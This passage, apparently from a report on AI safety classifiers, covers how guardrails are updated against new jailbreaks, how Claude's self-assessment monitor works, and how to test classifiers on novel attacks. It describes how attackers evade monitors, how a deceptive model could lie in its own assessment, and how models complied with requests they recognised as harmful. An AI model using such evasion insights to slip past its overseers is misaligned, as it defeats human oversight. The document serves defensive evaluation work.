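Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that does include such prompts. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used it since April 2026 to update the guardrail it sells to customers. A round of updating goes as follows:

1. Security staff confirm that a threat is getting past the guardrail, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.
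2. Language models use the examples to write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless.
3. Other automated checks remove faulty items and select those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones.
4. The system trains a new guardrail from scratch on all the data collected so far.
5. If the new version has an F1 of at least 0.95 on the new threat and has not lost more than 0.05 on any earlier one, it can replace the old version. Otherwise the system trains it further or writes new data.

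For a new jailbreak method, the system rewrites harmless requests in the same style so that the guardrail can't simply learn to block the style. For a new kind of harm, it writes harmless requests on the same topic, such as requests for advice that discourages gambling.

Ming and colleagues' role-play results show why a test needs harmless prompts in the same style as the attack. Before the update, Sangfor's guardrail flagged 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it flagged 98% of the harmful prompts and under 2% of the harmless ones. Without the harmless role-play prompts, the first test would have shown excellent recall on an unfamiliar attack and almost nothing to fix.

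The guardrail had the opposite problem with gambling, where it flagged only 43% of harmful requests. The system therefore adjusts its training data according to whether the current guardrail flags too much or too little. It keeps every difficult item, then adds more easy items from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles well. Reversing that choice for gambling gave a false-positive rate of 8.0% after training, instead of 1.5%.

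Most rounds took about 16 hours, and two that needed further training took about 24. Only two of those hours were human work, compared with 40–90 hours for Sangfor's old manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a less widely spoken language, because the language models that write the training data are weak in such languages.

These figures show how fast Sangfor can fix a gap after finding it. The paper also reports results over time, which can be used to check whether fixing one gap helps with the next. The table gives the guardrail's F1 (out of 100) on six threats, in the order the system learned them.

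| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, all the earlier updates together raised F1 by an average of about 7 points, while the threat's own update raised it by about 36. The guardrail therefore still needed examples of each threat to detect it well. Sangfor's system can adapt quickly to a new attack once it has those examples, but it gives much less protection to the first people who face the attack.

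The updated guardrail recognised new versions of the threats it had learned. Ming and colleagues tested it on three published attacks that were not in its training data but used the same jailbreak methods, and its final F1 scores were between 92 and 97. Scores on general safety tests changed little over the six updates.

### Unfamiliar harms in ordinary language

A distance test works best when an attack looks unusual. Misinformation can look like any other text, so Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the threats they had collected. On both kinds of misinformation, the distance test flagged nothing and AdaptiveGuard never updated. Its final F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.8. Ming and colleagues built a competing system, but their result fits AdaptiveGuard's design, because its designers trained the distance test to separate jailbreaks from plain language.

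Sangfor's system uses a different distance to search for new topics. It converts each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with the training data:

*s*(*x*) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) between *x* and its 10 nearest training examples.

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two conversations have similar meanings, so a conversation on a topic missing from the training data has a high *s*. The system groups these conversations by topic and sends any group of at least 30 to staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless new topic or noise.

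With a minimum group size, staff don't have to review every odd conversation, but an attacker who needs only a few conversations will never produce a group of 30. Sangfor has learned of most new harms from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't detect harm that emerges over a longer conversation.

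### Learning from one example

An earlier study suggests that a developer may need only one example, not the 30 or more that Sangfor asks for. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model one example of each jailbreak strategy, had it write many similar prompts, and trained a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of attacks similar to the examples by a factor of more than 240. For less similar variants, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15, which would reduce a 30% success rate to 2%.

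The classifier had been shown the strategies used in the variants, so this is again evidence about known families of attack. A developer also has to find the one example. By May 2025, Anthropic counted rapid response among its safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The main drawback of retraining is that a new attack keeps working until developers find it, confirm it, retrain the classifier and release the new version. Ming and colleagues have cut retraining to less than a day, and write that the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass a release review. If an attack takes three months to surface, saving two days of retraining makes little difference.

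Another reason Sangfor keeps a person in charge of confirming threats is that an attacker could send misleading examples to a system that updated itself on whatever looked new.

### Having a capable model review the conversation

Specialised classifiers are often small models with a narrow task. A larger general-purpose model may recognise a harm it was not trained to detect, because it has learned from a much wider range of text. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that asking general-purpose models whether a request was harmful worked much better than using specialised products. The products recognised some known jailbreak patterns but sometimes missed almost all the harmful questions asked directly.

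The drawback is cost, since a large model has to process the entire conversation again. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids most of that cost. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Claude's earlier calculations on the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a short assessment.

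*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computing at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would equal recall only if that classifier were always right. A new kind of misuse that both missed would not change the 78%.

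Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, Claude learned to imitate example assessments that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote based on Anthropic's full safety rules. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using the right format, labelling the harm and any refusal correctly, and matching the stronger model's priority score. Claude may therefore also miss any harms that the stronger model misses.

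The most relevant result for new attacks comes from a test reported by 凤凰网. The researchers removed every example of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training, then tested Claude on the harm they had removed. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This directly tests the third degree of novelty, a new kind of harm, and the result is much better than what Sangfor's guardrail achieved before each update.

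Claude's training for this task left out hacking and fraud, but Claude would have learned a great deal about both from its general training. A harm that people have rarely written about, or one that looks like legitimate research, could be much harder to recognise. The toxin projects that Anthropic's classifiers allowed would have been a more demanding test.

How well self-assessment works also depends heavily on the model. In a comparison of four model sizes, recall was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. A company that runs a small model to save money can't expect the same protection.

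### Why Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block answers

Self-assessment was much less effective as a live defence. When the researchers used it to block attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to 凤凰网, this is because attackers can see which prompt was blocked and keep changing it until one works. Such adaptive attackers can make a detector with a high score on past misuse look much weaker.

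Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers get no feedback. Each day, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to the security team. By then, the attacker has already received the answers, so the review is of little use if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. It can still stop an operation that needs weeks of help.

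Grouping also makes a 1% false-positive rate more tolerable. An honest account with 100 conversations a day will average one false flag a day. If the errors are independent, it will get five or more on only about 0.4% of days. An account with ten harmful conversations would get about eight flags at a 78% detection rate. The errors will not be fully independent, though, because many conversations at a security company may look suspicious for the same reason. An administrator can address this by adding a note to the assessment instruction that names the approved research, so that Claude flags only work outside it.

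Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led to the discovery of a group that was using Claude to automate investment scams against people whose trust the group had gained online.

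These cases show that self-assessment catches some misuse that the existing classifiers miss, but they don't show how much misuse both still miss. Grouping flags helps detect harm spread over many conversations only if at least some of those conversations look harmful on their own.

### When the reviewer has already been misled

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets Claude to give a harmful answer might also get it to judge that answer acceptable. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker has not already misled it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and independent controls that the main model can't override.

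The objection is serious, but a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than 50%. In the dating-app case, Claude sometimes noted the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway. Asking the model for an assessment afterwards could work well for these failures, because it can already identify the harm.

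Self-assessment would work less well if the jailbreak had misled the model about the purpose of the conversation, for example by presenting an attack as an authorised security test. An outside reviewer would read the same words and could be fooled too, so it is only partly independent. The 54% success rate against live blocking shows that attackers can often find prompts that get both a harmful answer and a clean assessment, at least when they can see the result of each attempt. Self-assessment is also a poor check on a model that deceives people on purpose, because such a model could lie in the assessment too.

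A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Suppose a separate classifier misses 20% of attacks and Claude's self-assessment misses 22%. If their errors are unrelated, only 4.4% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the classifier also misleads Claude, 20% still get past both.

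## How should a classifier be tested if new attacks are what matters?

No single test shows how well a classifier handles new attacks. Testers can measure recall on new ways of reaching a familiar harm by keeping some attack families out of training and then testing on them, or by paying people to invent attacks. Finding harms that nobody has defined yet requires reviewing real conversations that the classifier let through, which usually only the company running it can do.

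### How the mix of attacks changes recall

The hypothetical classifier described earlier has 98% recall on known attack families and 60% on novel ones. Its overall recall is (1 − *q*) × 0.98 + *q* × 0.60, where *q* is the share of attacks that are novel.

| Share of attacks that are novel (made up) | Overall recall | Share of missed attacks that are novel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 51% |
| 20% | 90% | 83% |
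| 50% | 79% | 95% |

If a classifier catches 98% of attacks from known families and 60% of novel ones, its overall recall is 96% when 5% of attacks are novel. A developer who sees only that figure would find little wrong, even though about half of the missed attacks are novel. When half of all attacks are novel, overall recall falls to 79%. Raising recall on known families from 98% to 99% would then add half a percentage point, while raising recall on novel attacks from 60% to 70% would add five.

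Nobody knows *q* in advance, and it varies between attackers. Each test also has its own *q*, which is close to 0 for a collection of published jailbreaks that the developer could have trained on and 1 for a held-out family. A test's overall score predicts recall in real use only if *q* is about the same in both.

### What each kind of test can measure

| Test | New wording | New family | New kind of harm | Harm spread over many requests |
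|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack set | Yes | Only by chance | Only by chance | No |
| Held-out families | Yes | Yes | If testers hold out a harm | No |
| Time-ordered split | Yes | Yes | If one appears in the data | No |
| Paid human attackers | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Bug bounty | Examples, no recall | Examples, no recall | Rarely | Rarely |
| Audit of real traffic | Yes | Yes | If reviewers recognise it | If reviewers see whole accounts |

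A standard attack set is a fixed collection that testers use on many systems, which makes the scores comparable. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a recent one from an industry consortium. They sent 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm to eight openly available models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure is

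resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to jailbreak versions.

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the gap averaged about zero for the five larger ones.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may not have understood the rewritten prompts. Maple and colleagues also suggest that a model might refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A classifier could score well for the same reason. Testers can check for this by rewriting harmless requests in the style of the attack, as Sangfor did with role play.

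The consortium keeps its attack set secret, so developers can't train on the exact prompts. But the techniques come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and the consortium does not try to develop new ones, so the benchmark mostly tests new wordings of known techniques. A standard set can include attack families that are new to a particular classifier, but only someone who knows the classifier's training data can tell. The disguised prompts that Yang and colleagues tried on Llama Guard seem to have been new to it.

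*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that real attacks will inevitably differ from a fixed test set. It found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with novel attacks, so a very good score on a public benchmark may be a sign of overfitting.

Holding out whole attack families removes doubt about whether the classifier trained on the attacks used to test it. Results have ranged from near-perfect to poor, depending on how much the new attacks resembled the old ones. The tester still chooses which families to hold out, whereas in a time-ordered split, like those in the Android malware studies, new families appear as often as they did in reality. If testers label the families, they can also estimate *q* for that period. The same test can show whether the false-positive rate is drifting.

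Piet and colleagues point out that most jailbreak datasets lack the dates needed for this. They also describe how one person finds a jailbreak and many others adopt it later. If developers retrain a classifier every week, most uses of a jailbreak may come after the classifier has learned it. Average recall could then be very high even if the classifier missed every new attack during its first week, so testers should report recall on early uses separately.

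Paid attackers can adapt, and they can invent a family of attacks that no tester thought to hold out. Automated attacks can also adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that they can systematically get past defences but are not yet reliable, so withstanding them is necessary but not sufficient. A fixed list of forbidden subjects, like the one in Anthropic's tests, leaves new kinds of harm mostly untested.

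Bug bounties and other reporting schemes continue after a product's launch. For example, Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Each valid report proves that a gap exists, but nobody counts the failed attempts, and a lack of reports may only mean that few people looked. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with any concrete reporting route. For other developers, a lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that gaps are absent.

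### Reviewing what the classifier let through

In an audit of real traffic, reviewers read a random sample of conversations that the classifier allowed and count the harmful ones. Misuse is rare, so the sample must be very large. If reviewers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 3,000, the formula used earlier for the eight missed contracts shows that the true rate among allowed conversations could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

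Reviewers can get more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious and correcting for it afterwards. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier lets through a million conversations, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 20 harmful ones. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. The estimated number of harmful conversations that got through is

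20 × (10,000 / 1,000) + 1 × (990,000 / 1,000) = 200 + 990 = 1,190.

Most of that estimate comes from a single conversation. The 95% range for the low-scoring conversations alone is about 25 to 5,500. Attacks that the classifier mistakes for harmless also get low scores, so the audit is least precise about the attacks of most interest here. It can still reveal a harm that no rule covers, as long as the reviewers recognise it.

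### Who decides whether an attack worked

Tests of whole systems also need a person or model (the grader) to decide whether an attack obtained something harmful. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the choice of grader affects conclusions about how strong an attack is and how much a defence helps.

An automatic grader is also a classifier, so unfamiliar attacks can fool it too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes altered answers that were still harmful but that graders scored as safe. It also cites earlier work in which graders became less accurate when the attacks, models or data changed. If a new disguise gets past both the classifier and the grader, the test will record a success for the classifier. Graders can also make the opposite mistake. Those that Maple and colleagues used tended to label safe answers as unsafe. People should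 therefore check a sample of the grades for each new family of attacks.

### Fifty attempts

Recall describes a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. As a made-up example, suppose someone makes 50 independent attempts and the classifier catches each with a probability of 98%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance that an attacker succeeds can be much lower or much higher. Suppose a classifier catches every attack from 49 of 50 families and none from the other, for an average recall of 98%. An attacker who picks one family at random and rewords the same attack 50 times will succeed only 2% of the time, because rewording a blocked attack doesn't help, while an attacker who tries each family once is certain to succeed.

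Attackers who learn from failure are also more likely to get through. If the probability of success starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points after each failure, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 97%. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates the danger from people who repeat one idea and understates it from people who vary their methods and learn. The latter are also more likely to find a new family of attacks.

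*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that attacks people used to break AI agents in tests also worked on production systems. One discovery can therefore lead to many successful attacks, so attempts by different people are not independent either.

Success was uneven in a public contest to break AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site run by an AI security company, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in November 2026, counting each message as an attempt. Of these, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who sent 50 messages would have a 76% chance of at least one success. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, but only 26% of participants ever succeeded.

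Part of the explanation is probably that many people sent only a few messages and left. Success rates also varied across models, from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. But the people who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each, so many of them presumably reused an attack that worked.

### What Gray Swan's tracker shows

Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to test newly released models. It has published, for 54 models, the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The last column of the table is calculated from those scores.

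| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

A low rate on this test is better evidence about new attacks than the same rate on published jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and the attacks come from people who adapted to a model's responses. Gray Swan says on its marketing page, *Test Safety at Scale*, that it rewards participants for finding new techniques instead of repeating known ones.

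But the attacks Gray Swan stores and reuses no longer adapt to the model being tested. A good score also doesn't show how the safeguards would do against untested harms or, as the last column suggests, against a persistent attacker. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't count the attack families or check whether a developer trained on similar attacks. As in other outside tests, the score also reflects the model's own refusals.

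The contests also don't give a simple record of progress, because the models and tasks changed between them. In a spring 2025 contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The 2.8% in November 2026 is slightly lower, but the difference is not evidence that safeguards improved.

### What the Safety Index shows

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, is a more basic measure that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals.

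Including harmless requests on the same subjects is a strength, because a model can't get a top score by refusing everything that mentions explosives. A good score shows that a system can tell clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones and that familiar tricks don't easily change its answers.

The index shows little about new families of attack, because it deliberately uses common techniques and developers can obtain the four public evaluations. It shows even less about new kinds of harm, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This leaves out borderline research, such as the toxin projects that Anthropic's classifiers allowed. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated techniques.

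The index also measures different things for different models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, so any classifiers on those services are part of the test. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers. That is reasonable, because an attacker could do the same. But it means a closed model's lead might come from its classifier, its training or both. To find out what a classifier adds, testers would have to run the same attacks with and without it.

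### Grading jailbreaks after discovery

Once someone finds a jailbreak, developers need to decide how serious it is. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level intended to be several times as serious as the one below. The table shows what earns a high score on each of the scale's four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score |
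|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponization | A real attack that takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | A technique that is already public |

The total score sets a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but cannot lower it. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale.

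The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, made a similar proposal in November 2026. According to Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the proposed framework rates a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is based on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws.

A shared scale could help settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and the US government over the Fable 5 jailbreak. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers often dispute the severity of what outsiders report.

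A severity grade describes one attack that a classifier missed, so grades can't measure recall, the share of all attacks that the classifier catches. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and one that catches 50% could each have a single CJS-3 jailbreak on record, if hardly anyone had tested the weaker one. FAR.AI's estimates of an attacker's costs, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, are more informative about recall because they also reflect failed attempts.

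A jailbreak can even get a lower grade because it is new. In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Either technique gets the full score once it is public, when every developer can also train on it. This scoring makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but low grades are not evidence that a classifier handles new attacks well.

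### What a report should state

Published results often leave out information readers need to judge them. MLCommons (2026) complains that benchmarks cover attack families unevenly, so different organisations in effect test different sets of attacks and find it hard to justify their coverage to auditors and regulators. Cisco proposes that developers publish attack success rates by strategy family with every model release. It also proposes that they hold back a release if results get worse on the most important attack procedures and types of content. This second check would help catch cases where training on one attack family weakens detection of another.

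For a safety classifier, a report should state at least the following.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Families in the training data | An attack is new only relative to these |
| Families held out | Recall on these should stand apart from recall on known families |
| Dates of the training and test data | Attacks and ordinary requests both change |
| Threshold, and when the testers set it | A threshold chosen after seeing the new attacks inflates recall |
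| False-positive rate, and on what text | A classifier can catch anything unusual by flagging everything unusual |
| Number of independent families | A thousand versions of one attack are close to one piece of evidence |

The number of independent attack families in a test is perhaps the easiest thing to overlook. Suppose a classifier catches all 2,000 test prompts, but they come from only five families. If those five are a random sample of the families it will face, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of families it misses is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 families, all caught. Hawkins and colleagues held out five.

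A made-up report that met this standard might read: "We trained on 12 attack families collected before March 2026 and held out four that appeared later. We set the threshold in advance to flag 1% of harmless requests, including those in jailbreak formats. Recall was 97% on new prompts from the 12 known families and 71% on the four held-out ones." A reader could work out overall recall for any *q*, and would know that the 71% is based on four families, however many prompts the testers used.
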